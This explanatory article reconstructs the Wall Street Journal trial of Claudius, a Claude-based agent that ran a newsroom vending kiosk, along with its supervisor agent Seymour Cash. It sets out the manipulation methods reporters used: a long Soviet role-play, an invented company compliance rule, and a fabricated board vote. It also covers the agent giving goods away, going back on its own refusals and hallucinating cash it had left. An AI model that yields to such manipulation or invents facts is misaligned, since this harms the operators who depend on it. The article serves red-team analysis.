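# The Wall Street Journal newsroom trial of a Claude-run vending machine

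## The shop agent, the companies behind it and the newsroom setup

For about three weeks in November and December 2025, a software agent named Claudius ran a snack kiosk at a loss in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Claudius was a customised version of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace chat program. The customers were journalists, and they talked it into cutting every price to zero and buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish. Anthropic then brought in a second Claude-based agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius, but a reporter got Seymour Cash to stand down by producing documents from a board meeting that never took place.

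Nearly everything public about the trial comes from two texts published on 18 December 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) is a column by Joanna Stern, then the paper's technology columnist, and includes chat excerpts. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) is mostly about shops in Anthropic's own offices and has only a few sentences on the newsroom. Most of the detail therefore comes from Stern, who took part in the trial and stocked the kiosk herself. She also wrote to entertain, and Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026) listed the vending machine among her "stunts".

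A language model on its own produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model with tools and a standing goal, so it can act over many steps. Claudius worked for weeks and could search the web, change prices and post messages. An agent's goal comes from the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before any conversation starts. A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at one time. A shop that trades for weeks produces far more chat and bookkeeping than the window holds, so the agent has to keep notes and look things up again. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic classed the reporters' mischief as red teaming.

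### Project Vend before the newsroom

The kiosk was part of Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic and a startup called Andon Labs let Claude run small real shops. The first shop, a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025 and ran for about a month. Anthropic's first *Project Vend* report (June 2025) reproduces part of the system prompt. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was told that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It was also told that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee.

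Claudius did not make a profit. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and other staff asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, so it sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs about $15 online in the United States, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It handed out discount codes to people who asked nicely and gave some goods away. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

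Even then, Claudius gave in mainly over money. Anthropic's staff also tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances, but Claudius refused.

An exchange from that first month anticipated much of what happened later. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, so the correction did little to protect the shop from customers who could keep asking.

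Before it ran a real shop, Andon Labs wrote Vending-Bench, a simulation in which language models run a vending business, to measure whether they can stay on task over long periods. Andon Labs' founders told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that they built the real shop from almost the same code, replacing the simulated parts with real ones, and had a first version in about three days. They expected the agent to curate snacks by looking at what sold, buying more of it and occasionally trying something new. They had not designed it to take orders, but customers began sending requests over Slack, often for very strange things, and that became the part people cared about. The newsroom later used this unplanned channel to talk the agent into giving away goods.

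Andon Labs was founded in 2023 and aims at "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", according to *Andon Labs*, its company profile at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed it. In 2025, however, the company still relied on human checks. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how people copied an employee's Slack profile and used it to persuade an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got a laptop, because a human still had to complete every purchase. Andon Labs said it would keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until its models and controls could withstand such tricks. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vending machine experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

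After the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs rebuilt the shop. They moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave it software to track customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. They also added Seymour Cash as chief executive. Shops opened in New York and London, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on.

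By then, the customers had changed too. Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to trick the agent, for instance by asking to buy gold bars below the market price, but an AI-run shop in the office had become normal and the company noticed that they were losing interest. Anthropic says it went to the newsroom for this reason, because it wanted fresh testers and an "adversarial environment we didn't control". It also lists its colleagues' growing weariness of haggling among the things that helped the shop's results. This suggests a second reason for the move, though Anthropic doesn't quite draw the conclusion itself. Better results from tired customers are weak evidence that the agent had become a better shopkeeper, and only testers who were not yet bored could show whether it had.

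Journalists were a reasonable choice for this, since persistent questioning is a large part of their job. They were also further from the industry than earlier customers. Stern writes in The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic invited the paper to be the "first outsiders" to try a newer version of the machine. The newsroom may well have been the first site outside AI and AI-adjacent companies, but users elsewhere had already tried to trick the agent. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven machines at such companies, with more than 500 users in total, and agents there faced attempts to fool them several times a day.

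Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Stern that the test used a snack machine because it was the simplest real-world version of a business: things go in, things go out, and people pay for them.

### The kiosk and an ordinary sale

The Wall Street Journal describes the newsroom's vending machine as an IKEA-style cabinet with a large fridge bolted to its side and a touch screen for checkout. It had no vending coils, door locks or sensors, so anyone could open it and take something, and payment depended on the honour system. Stern bolted a makeshift security camera to the top. Nothing in her description suggests that Claudius could see the images, so the camera was presumably for human use.

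Andon Labs built the hardware and the software connections and handled the setup. Anthropic supplied the model. Stern, who calls herself the vending machine attendant, did the daily physical work.

Her chat log with Claudius about Chomps, a brand of beef stick, records the start of an ordinary sale. At 11:27 one morning she suggested adding them. Within the same minute Claudius replied that it definitely would, named a 24-count box of the original flavour, and said that it would place an order once it had finished its research. At 11:28 it thanked her for her encouragement and promised updates. The published exchange ends there, but Stern's account of the agent's duties supplies the remaining steps:

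1. A journalist asks for a product in Slack.
2. Claudius searches the web, compares offers and decides whether to stock the product. If it finds a reasonable one, it adds the item to an inventory dashboard.
3. In the first version of the setup, Stern approves or rejects the purchase. In the second, Claudius can go ahead without approval if the order comes to $80 or less.
4. The supplier delivers to the newsroom, and Stern receives the parcel.
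5. Stern puts the goods in the cabinet or the fridge and logs what is inside.
6. Claudius sets a price, which the software copies to the touch screen. Customers may haggle over it in Slack, and Claudius may change it.
7. The customer takes the item, selects it on the touch screen and pays by card or phone. The tap on the screen is also how Claudius learns that something has sold.

Humans did all the physical work, and in the first version they could also veto spending. Claudius did the research, decided what to stock, set the prices and handled the conversations. Those are most of the decisions that determine whether a retailer makes money, so the trial was a nontrivial test of business judgement even with the physical help.

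Claudius's information about the newsroom came almost entirely from what people typed and tapped, and the people typing had an interest in the outcome. If a reporter took a bag of crisps without tapping the screen, the records would still list the bag as stock. If someone wrote in Slack that a parcel had arrived broken, or that company policy forbade charging for snacks, Claudius could not go and check. A human shopkeeper has to deal with liars too, but can usually check a few things in person.

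In the Chomps log, Claudius also committed to the product before it knew the price. This did no harm, since beef sticks are a sensible thing to sell in an office, but Andon Labs had meant the agent to behave differently. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told Latent Space that they had pictured something like an entrepreneur, which would hear a request and perhaps stock the item if five other people wanted it too. In the first San Francisco shop, the agent simply did what each person asked. Claudius handled Stern's request in much the same way, with a single customer and no sign of wider demand.

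### Two versions in three weeks

The newsroom tested two systems, one after the other, and a good deal of confusion about the trial comes from treating them as one. The figures below are Stern's, except for the last row, which follows from Anthropic's statement that the reporters tried the setups from both phases of Project Vend.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
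| Supervisor | None | Seymour Cash, a second Claude-based agent |
| Spending authority | A human approved each purchase | Orders of up to $80 without approval |
| Approximate dates | About a week, starting in the second half of November 2025 | About two weeks, ending in December 2025 |
| Counterpart in Anthropic's offices | Phase one, early 2025 | Phase two, later in 2025 |

The instructions seem to have changed less than the rest of the setup. Stern quotes the newsroom prompt's instruction to "generate profits by stocking the machine with popular products", which is almost word for word the San Francisco wording. She gives the overall starting balance as $1,000.

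The first column lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a little surprising because Anthropic had offered the paper a newer, smarter model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had sold tungsten cubes at a loss in the spring, and Anthropic had since replaced it in its own shops. The first week's failures are therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic's better models could do in November 2025. The second version is a fairer test, so its failures deserve more weight.

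Anthropic says it did not train a special shopkeeping model for phase two or add sophisticated guardrails against jailbreaks. Guardrails are training, instructions or filters meant to stop a model from doing certain things, and a jailbreak is a message that gets a model to ignore them. The changes were mostly ones a business would make to help a struggling employee: better tools, clearer procedures and a manager.

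Accounts of the $80 allowance appear to conflict. Anthropic writes that in phase two it still gave Claudius no payment interface, so that the agent would always check with a human before buying. Stern writes that the second version could make small orders on its own. The newsroom setup may have been looser than the one in Anthropic's offices, or Claudius may have been able to decide on small orders by itself while someone at Andon Labs still paid for them. The second reading would reconcile the two accounts and fits the company's stated practice in August, but neither December text confirms it.

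Stern gives few exact dates, so parts of the sequence are reconstruction:

- Mid-November 2025: Stern accepts Anthropic's invitation.
- Second half of November: the first version comes online, initially for a handful of colleagues in the Slack channel. Stern later opens the channel to nearly 70 journalists.
- About a week after the start: Anthropic's second version, with Seymour Cash, takes over.
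- December, about three weeks after the start: Andon Labs shuts Claudius down.
- 18 December: the Journal publishes Stern's column, and Anthropic publishes its report on phase two.

The trial began no later than about 27 November, three weeks before publication, and not much before the 15th, because the agreement was made in mid-November. On this timeline, the first version was available to reporters for only about a week, and to only a small group for part of that time.

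## How reporters talked the first version into charging nothing

When the first version came online, only a handful of Stern's colleagues were in the Slack channel, and Claudius turned down some of their stranger requests. The Wall Street Journal printed three of its replies. Claudius said it would not order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions", and would not sell cigarettes because they have age restrictions, require a special licence and aren't appropriate for an office vending machine. It said only that it was concerned about selling underwear in an office.

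Stern calls the agent of those first days a stickler for the rules. The three replies show that it could refuse requests, but they are all about what to stock. Nothing published shows the first version refusing to cut a price, and there was little reason to expect it to, given Claudius's relapses into discounting in Anthropic's own office. By Stern's account, Claudius later went back on its refusals too. It offered to buy cigarettes and underwear, and it did buy a PlayStation, the item it had ruled out most emphatically.

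Prices were also easier to influence than purchases because of how Andon Labs set up the shop. Stern could veto purchases, but she mentions no such check on prices. Reporters therefore had to persuade both Claudius and Stern to get a games console, but only Claudius to get free crisps. Stern doesn't mention a minimum price either, so Claudius could presumably set prices to zero.

Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. She writes that the agent's defences weakened the more they negotiated with it. One reason to expect this is the number of people trying. Suppose 70 people each make one attempt to get free snacks, and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^70, or about 50%. The real attempts were not independent, since reporters could read each other's messages, and many presumably tried more than once. But one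 success lowered the price for everybody, and a refusal didn't stop the next person from trying.

By the time the prices fell, the crowd had grown, but Claudius had also been trading and chatting for longer. Anthropic and Andon Labs later said that its overfull context window might explain its collapse. Stern's account doesn't separate the effect of the additional people from that of the accumulated text.

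### Katherine Long's Soviet vending machine

By Stern's account, Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, started by trying to persuade Claudius that it was a 1962 Soviet machine in a basement at Moscow State University, rather than by asking for a discount. This took hours and more than 140 messages. Stern calls them "back-and-forth" messages, which suggests that the count includes Claudius's replies and that Long wrote about half. *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Wilkins's retelling for the technology site Futurism, calls them 140 "prompts", which would mean Long wrote about twice as many.

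A language model produces text that fits the text already in front of it. Claudius's system prompt described a business that had to generate profits. Each of Long's messages described something else, and whenever Claudius answered in character, its reply added more text supporting the new role. The role could change which actions seemed fitting, even though it contained no orders. A state-owned machine in a Moscow basement has much less reason to refuse free snacks than a business with a profit target. This is an inference from how role-play generally works on language models, as no published excerpt shows Claudius speaking as the Soviet machine.

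Ploum (2025), in *Prepare for That Stupid World*, a blog post about the Journal's video, found the whole episode embarrassing because the reporters had spent hours chatting and even queued for a Coke they could have bought with a few minutes' pay at minimum wage. A commenter on Hacker News, in a thread copied by the site frontpage, complained that most customers don't want to ruin a business they rely on, so a fairer test would use a journalist who tried to make the shop work.

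Both are right that ordinary customers would rarely go to this much trouble. But Long's effort led to an offer of free goods for the whole newsroom, which was worth more than one Coke. Some people also make a living from patient deception, and another commenter in the same thread guessed that Facebook scammers would have needed less time than the journalists.

### The "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All"

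Stern writes that Long eventually got Claudius to embrace its communist roots, and that it then "ironically" declared an Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All. The best evidence for this step is the announcement itself, which the Journal printed. Claudius posted it at 1:45 p.m. on a day Stern doesn't name, telling all Journal staff that everything in the vending machine would be free from noon to 2 p.m. the coming Monday. Given the approximate dates of the trial, that Monday was probably 24 November or 1 December.

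Claudius had promised two hours, but Stern writes that the offer was meant to last "only a day". She was most likely writing loosely about an event that fell on a single day, though Claudius may have extended the offer in a message the Journal didn't print. Wilkins's retelling gives the length as a few hours, which is closer to the printed announcement than Stern's original column is.

Claudius described the giveaway as an economic experiment and invited staff to be part of its "market behavior research", in which they would experience supply and demand without price signals. The announcement doesn't mention the Soviet Union, Moscow or communism. It calls the event a revolution in snack economics, but a shop could use that phrase to advertise any sale.

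This sits awkwardly with the popular version of the story. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* has Claudius returning to its communist roots, and *This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything*, a post on the blog kottke.org, has the journalists converting the machine to communism. Yet the printed text reads like a promotion by a retailer with an interest in economics. There are at least two ways to fit the pieces together:

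- Claudius accepted the Soviet role, and the capitalist title was a joke made from inside it. This is roughly what Stern's word "ironically" implies.
- The role loosened Claudius's attachment to charging money, but the idea of an experiment is what actually produced the offer. Long may have suggested that idea, or Claudius may have come up with it.

The Hacker News commenter who wanted a fairer test said the trick was to convince the AI that it lived in a communist country and was part of an experiment in capitalism. If so, the title makes sense, because a free market would be new for a Soviet vending machine. But this is one viewer's summary of the Journal's coverage, and no printed message from Long confirms it.

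The plan was poorly designed as research because Claudius named no question to answer and no quantity to measure. Its sales records also depended on customers tapping the touch screen, which they had little reason to do when everything was free, so after a busy two hours Claudius could easily have known less about its stock than before.

The research idea was more useful as a justification. Shops do give things away for a short time to attract customers or find out what they like, so a two-hour experiment can pass as part of running a business, while permanently free snacks can't. It isn't clear that Long's role-play made Claudius drop its goal of making a profit. It may only have led Claudius to a story in which giving everything away for two hours was compatible with that goal. Even this is uncertain, because Claudius wrote the announcement to advertise the event to customers, and a model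 can produce a fluent reason for a decision even if that reason played no part in it.

The time limit protected everything Stern would stock later, but it did little to protect what was already on the shelves. Claudius set no limit on how much each person could take, and the cabinet had no lock. Nearly 70 people had access to the channel and could have emptied the shelves well before 2 p.m.

### The missing messages

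The announcement is the only part of the conversation between Long and Claudius in print. Anthropic's report confirms that reporters got free things, but refers readers to the Journal for the creative ways they did it. Stern's column is therefore the only source for the role-play, the number of messages and the hours it took.

This matters because different conversations could have ended in the same announcement, and each would call for a different fix. Claudius might have refused for 130 messages and then given way all at once to a particular argument, in which case it needs a defence against that argument. It might have slid gradually, first playing along with the Soviet setting as a harmless game, then agreeing that prices were unfair, then proposing an event. In that case it needs something that brings it back to its instructions during long conversations. Or it might have been willing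 to hold a free promotion from early on, in which case Long's hours of Soviet history did little to persuade it, and the sensible fix is to take away its power to set a price of zero.

The most useful detail in the log would be which message first mentioned free goods, and who wrote it. Without the log, the turning point can't be located. Nobody ran a comparison, such as 140 messages of ordinary pleading with no Soviet setting, so it isn't clear that the role had more effect than persistence alone.

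### Rob Barry's compliance rule

The Free-for-All had an end time until Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, got rid of it. He told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, a rule Stern called "clearly fake", and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius complied, and every price on the vending machine dropped to zero.

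Barry's demand for free goods doesn't follow from his complaint that Claudius had broken a rule about people's identities. The remedy for that would be to delete a message or apologise to someone, not to change prices. Barry may have presented free goods as a penalty, or as a stopgap until the shop was back in compliance, but Stern doesn't explain the link. Wilkins avoids the problem by writing that Barry convinced the bot that charging for goods was against Journal policy. That version makes Claudius look more sensible than it was, because an agent that believed in such a policy would at least be following it. On Stern's account, Claudius had no evidence for the rule it accepted, and the remedy it agreed to was unrelated to that rule.

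Long had given Claudius a role and a setting in which free snacks might seem like a good idea, but Claudius still had to want to hold the event. Barry instead claimed that Claudius had an obligation under the Journal's rules. It was reasonable to think those rules applied, since the shop stood in the Journal's offices and served its staff. Claudius couldn't justify breaking them to make a profit, and they would still apply after the promotion ended at 2 p.m.

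Deference to rules can also be useful, as in a case Anthropic describes from the second phase in its own offices. A product engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash called the deal off. An agent that dismissed every rule people cited to it would have gone ahead with an illegal trade.

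Unlike the rule Barry cited, the onion law exists and anyone can look it up. A newspaper's internal rules are mostly not on the web, so Claudius's search tool was of little use for checking Barry's claim. Claudius could still have asked him for the text of the rule, or asked Stern whether there was one, and kept charging in the meantime. Charging for snacks for a few more hours would have done little harm even if the rule had been real. Stern doesn't report that Claudius asked either question, but she quotes little of the exchange, so it may have.

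Stern's account doesn't show whether claimed authority works faster than role-play. Long needed more than 140 messages, but Stern covers Barry's success in a few sentences and doesn't say how many messages he sent. Barry also made his demand after Claudius had already announced a free event. If that announcement was still in Claudius's context window or notes, Claudius had a precedent for charging nothing, and Barry only had to make the exception permanent. The same demand might have failed on the first morning, but no one tried it then.

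Under the Free-for-All, the most the shop could lose was whatever was on the shelves between noon and 2 p.m. Barry's change left prices at zero with no end date, so the shop could lose everything Stern stocked from then on. TechEBlog's *Anthropic AI Vending Machine* reports that Claudius marked the change by declaring a "Snack Liberation Day", with everything free until further notice. That detail is best treated as unconfirmed, because it isn't in Stern's column and TechEBlog also writes that the machine lost thousands of dollars, while Stern reports a little over $1,000.

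There is better evidence that the free period lasted. When the second version took over, Seymour Cash wrote to Claudius that it had "stopped the free promotion", which suggests that prices had stayed at zero until then. In the meantime, Claudius had approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, which it also gave away.

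## What the agent bought, who approved it and how much was lost

In its first days Claudius said it would not order PlayStation 5s under any conditions, but within about a week it had ordered one. Stern writes in The Wall Street Journal that someone talked it into buying the console for "marketing purposes", but she doesn't say who, or how long it took. Like the research idea behind the Free-for-All, the marketing rationale let Claudius present an odd decision as something a shop might do.

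### What arrived and what didn't

Much of the stock was ordinary. Stern mentions Diet Dr Pepper, Cool Ranch Doritos and menstrual products, and she loaded a lot of crisps, soda and sweets. The goods that made the trial famous got to very different stages:

- Bought and delivered: a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. Claudius gave all of them away.
- Offered, with no report of a purchase: stun guns, pepper spray, cigarettes and underwear.
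- Nearly bought: fresh emu eggs.

The offers are weaker evidence than the deliveries. Claudius promised things easily. Before it had looked up a price, for example, it told Stern that it would definitely add Chomps. An offer to buy stun guns shows that it no longer refused the request, but not that it found a seller or asked anyone to approve the order. Stern doesn't explain why the four products never arrived. She may have rejected them, the reporters may have lost interest once they had a screenshot, or Claudius may not have followed through.

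The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental body's incident monitor, describes the agent as "making illegal offers". Stern's column doesn't make that claim. Selling cigarettes without a licence would be illegal, as Claudius had pointed out, but it's less clear that offering to buy them would be.

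Claudius bought wine after objecting to cigarettes because of age restrictions and licences, although the same objections apply to wine. The cabinet had no way to check anyone's age, but the practical risk was small because customers in a newsroom are presumably all adults. None of the published messages show whether Claudius noticed the inconsistency.

Stern mentions the emu eggs only in a parenthesis, while describing how colleagues worked together in small groups to outsmart the agent. She says the purchase "almost happened" but doesn't say which version of Claudius was involved or what stopped the order, so the episode isn't evidence that either the human check or the agent's own judgement worked.

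### Who let the PlayStation through

Stern writes that Claudius "approved the purchase" of the PlayStation, the fish and the wine. But in the first version, purchases also needed Stern's approval, and she places all three around the time of Barry's compliance complaint, before the second version arrived. If the rule worked as she describes, Claudius chose the PlayStation and Stern, or someone standing in for her, let the order go ahead.

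This is an inference, since Stern never describes approving the console, but it doesn't depend much on the order of events. The second version could place orders of up to $80 each without approval, and Sony's cheapest PlayStation 5 offer that November cost about five times that. A person therefore had to agree to the purchase under either version, unless the limit failed or somebody ignored it.

This is easy to miss in other versions of the story. A copy of the column published by the Greek newspaper To Vima omits the list of Claudius's duties, which included the approval rule, so its readers learn only that Claudius approved the purchase. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* mentions the $80 allowance but not that it came with the second version.

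Stern had good reasons to approve the PlayStation. The trial was meant to find out what the agent would do, which would have been harder to see if she had blocked every silly order, and the purchase also made for a better column than a rejected request. The purchase is decent evidence about Claudius's judgement, because Claudius decided to buy a console it had sworn never to buy, but it is poor evidence about how much a business would lose if the approver were trying to protect the money. In the MacBook case that Andon Labs described in August, the human who had to complete the purchases prevented the loss. The newsroom also had a human check, but apparently nobody used it to stop the console purchase.

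Stern's account of the PlayStation purchase agrees with Anthropic's statement that its own agent always checked with a human before buying. The two seem to conflict only over small orders in the newsroom's second version, and both can be true if Claudius decided on those orders and someone at Andon Labs paid for them.

The first San Francisco shop had a similar arrangement. Anthropic explained in June that Claudius had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but the tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, so when Claudius placed an order, it was asking someone at Andon Labs to get the goods.

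If the newsroom worked the same way, the human in the loop paid for every order under $80 without asking whether it made sense, and so didn't prevent many mistakes on those orders.

The limit also offered only partial protection. Stern describes it as applying to individual orders and mentions no daily or weekly cap. It would have blocked another PlayStation but not a long series of bad small purchases, and twelve orders of $80 would have used $960 of the $1,000 starting balance. It didn't limit giveaways either, because those depend on prices. There is no report that anyone in the newsroom split a large request into small orders, though with 70 reporters looking for loopholes, someone might well have tried it eventually.

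Claudius lost money on the PlayStation because it bought the console for stock and then gave it away. If it had asked for $600 in advance, it would either have made a small profit or found that nobody was willing to pay. In phase two, Anthropic gave its own shopkeeper a tool for creating payment links so that it could collect the money before ordering anything. Stern doesn't say whether either newsroom version had this tool.

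### The missing ledger

Anthropic, Andon Labs and the Journal did not publish a ledger for the newsroom shop, and the only figures available are a few from the Journal. Claudius started with a balance of $1,000. After the PlayStation, fish and wine had arrived and Claudius had given them away, it was "more than $1,000 in the red". The Journal returned the PlayStation. The column's full headline gives the machine's loss as "hundreds of dollars", as does the Journal's blurb for Stern's video *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*.

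More than $1,000 and hundreds of dollars look like two different amounts. "In the red" is also ambiguous for a business that starts with money in the bank. It could refer to either of these:

- The total loss. If Claudius had lost $1,050 by then, its balance would be $1,000 − $1,050 = −$50.
- The overdraft. If its balance stood at −$1,050, it would have lost the starting $1,000 as well, for a total loss of $2,050.

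The extra $50 is just an example amount to illustrate "more than $1,000." The balance had dropped below zero whichever meaning Stern intended, but the total losses differ by $1,000 between the two.

The returned console may explain the headline, but Stern doesn't name the model, the seller or the price. *PlayStation 5 price changes in the U.S.* (PlayStation Blog, 2025) gives Sony's US list prices from 21 August as $549.99 for the standard PlayStation 5, $499.99 for the Digital Edition and $749.99 for the Pro. The first version of the shop probably overlapped with the Black Friday sales, which began on 21 November. *PlayStation's Black Friday Deals 2025* (PlayStation Blog, 2025) lists bundles at $399.99 for the Digital Edition and $449.99 for the standard console, and $100 off the Pro. The table below gives the loss that would remain after a full refund in each case, rounded to the nearest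 dollar and ignoring sales tax.

| Console | Refund | Remaining loss if the total loss was $1,050 | Remaining loss if the overdraft was $1,050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Edition bundle, Black Friday | $400 | $650 | $1,650 |
| Standard bundle, Black Friday | $450 | $600 | $1,600 |
| Digital Edition, list price | $500 | $550 | $1,550 |
| Standard, list price | $550 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Pro, Black Friday | $650 | $400 | $1,400 |
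| Pro, list price | $750 | $300 | $1,300 |

If Stern meant the total loss, returning any console on the list would bring it down to hundreds of dollars. This doesn't depend on the made-up $50, because a $550 refund would bring any original loss between $1,000 and $1,550 below $1,000. If she meant the overdraft, the loss must have been above $2,000, and even returning a Pro bought at full price would leave a loss of more than $1,250. Claudius would then have needed at least another $250 for the headline to be accurate.

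Another problem with the overdraft interpretation is that Claudius would have had to spend more than $2,000 in about a week, from a starting balance of $1,000, with a human approving each purchase and somebody covering the shortfall. That's possible, but it's a lot of spending for a snack machine. A total loss of $1,050 requires much less. A standard console would account for $550 of that, leaving about $500 for the fish, the wine and everything else that customers didn't pay for.

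So Stern most likely meant that the agent lost a little over $1,000 in total, before the refund cut the loss to several hundred. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* also describes losses "exceeding its initial budget", and the OECD entry gives over $1,000 in losses. Neither adds independent support, because the database lists only Stern's column as a report and the OECD entry gives no ledger of its own.

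This reconstruction could be wrong in several ways. The Journal "returned" the PlayStation, which may mean it sent the console back to Andon Labs or Anthropic rather than to a shop, and nobody has said whether Claudius's account received any money for it. The figures may also be for different dates. Stern's $1,000 is for the end of the first version, while the headline seems to cover the whole trial. In the two weeks after the first version ended, the second version sold some goods at normal prices and later gave things away again, and neither its takings nor its losses are public. The headline writer may also have been imprecise about the number.

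It's also unclear what happened to the account when the second version took over. If the newsroom prompt kept the San Francisco rule that a balance below zero means bankruptcy, Claudius was bankrupt after a week, but the shop kept trading for two more weeks. Andon Labs may have ignored the rule or given the second version more money. If it added money, the $1,000 loss and the headline might refer to different balances.

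If the reconstruction is roughly right, the list price of a standard PlayStation was about half of the first version's loss before the refund. In that case, the largest single mistake was one that a human could have vetoed and that the Journal could reverse by returning the console. Giving away all the snacks, which Long worked for hours to bring about, would have cost less than the console. Stern doesn't say who absorbed the remaining loss. The AI Incident Database lists both the Journal and Andon Labs as harmed parties, but it doesn't include how much either paid.

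### Counting stock on the honour system

The lack of sensors has a limited effect on the loss figures, because card and phone payments leave records, and so do purchases from suppliers. Andon Labs could therefore have known the cash balance fairly accurately even if every customer stole. It couldn't tell from those records how many goods were in the cabinet.

Suppose Stern logs a box of 24 beef sticks, customers tap the touch screen for 10 of them, and 6 are left on the shelf. The software would list 14 in stock, so 8 would be missing. People may have stolen them, or taken them without using the screen while everything was free, or Stern may have miscounted when she unpacked the box. Claudius could not tell which had happened, and neither could an outsider with the full sales data. Stern stocked the cabinet herself, so her statement that Claudius gave away nearly all its inventory is best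 read as a description of what she saw rather than the result of a count.

Claudius handled theft badly even when it was told about it. During phase two in Anthropic's offices, an employee reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items they had taken so it could message the thieves to demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

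One morning in the newsroom, Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius had told her it left there. Claudius had no body, so it couldn't have left any. Its claim was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Stern doesn't say how much Claudius promised or what the money was for, though a refund is a natural guess.

Claudius had also made things up at the San Francisco shop. Besides inventing a payment account, it announced on 1 April 2025 that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic said it didn't understand what had triggered the episode. The imaginary cash in the newsroom was a smaller matter and cost the shop nothing directly. It could still have distorted the accounts if Claudius had recorded the payment in its notes and then set prices or placed orders as if the money were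 gone, but Stern doesn't report what the notes contained.

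## The supervising agent and the fabricated board vote

Anthropic and Andon Labs added a second agent, Seymour Cash, because Claudius had given too much away in Anthropic's own offices. They had Seymour Cash keep watch over Claudius and prompted it to always put profit first. In Latent Space's *Reality* (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said Claudius behaved like a helpful assistant and so tended to say yes when people asked for free things. Logan Graham gave much the same reason on television. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* (2025) reports that one member of Graham's team got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount.

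### Targets, approvals and a private channel

Seymour Cash had a tool for setting Claudius "objectives and key results", a common corporate format for targets. Anthropic's examples are to sell 100 items this week and to try to make no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back through a Slack channel that Anthropic created for the two agents, where they also discussed strategy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's diagram of the arrangement, which shows Seymour Cash at the top, connected by Slack channels to Claudius, to human staff and to Clothius, an agent that designed branded merchandise.

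The supervising agent's job was to watch the money. In one message from the office shop, it praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75 and set two rules: all financial decisions needed the chief executive's approval, and no price could have a margin below 50%, so an item costing $1 had to sell for at least $2. It also gave a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter, of which the shop had earned $2,649.20. It miscalculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80, though the error was harmless.

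Anthropic doesn't say whether the software blocked discounts that Seymour Cash hadn't approved. If it didn't, the approval rule was only an instruction in a chat, and it worked only as long as both agents followed it. An incident from 2026, when the agents could order from Amazon themselves, suggests how weak such an instruction can be. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, told Latent Space that Seymour Cash had said it would buy an item itself and instructed Claudius not to. Claudius had already started the checkout and completed the order because it didn't read the message in time.

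Stern says little about Seymour Cash's design except that Anthropic programmed it to keep Claudius in line. The newsroom's second version presumably had the same targets and approval rule as the office version.

### Seymour Cash's record in Anthropic's offices

By the time of the newsroom trial, Seymour Cash had a track record. Anthropic reports these changes after its arrival:

| Measure | Result |
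|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of a customer, denied | Over 100 |
| The same requests, approved | About eight times as many as denied |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The shop granted fewer discounts, but the extra refunds may have outweighed the savings, because a full refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. Suppose a shop granted 100 discounts worth $2 each and 10 refunds worth $15 each, at a total cost of $350. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the cost rises to $490, with $40 in discounts and $450 in refunds. These amounts are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published the real ones, so it is unclear whether the shop gave up more or less money than before. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief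 executive.

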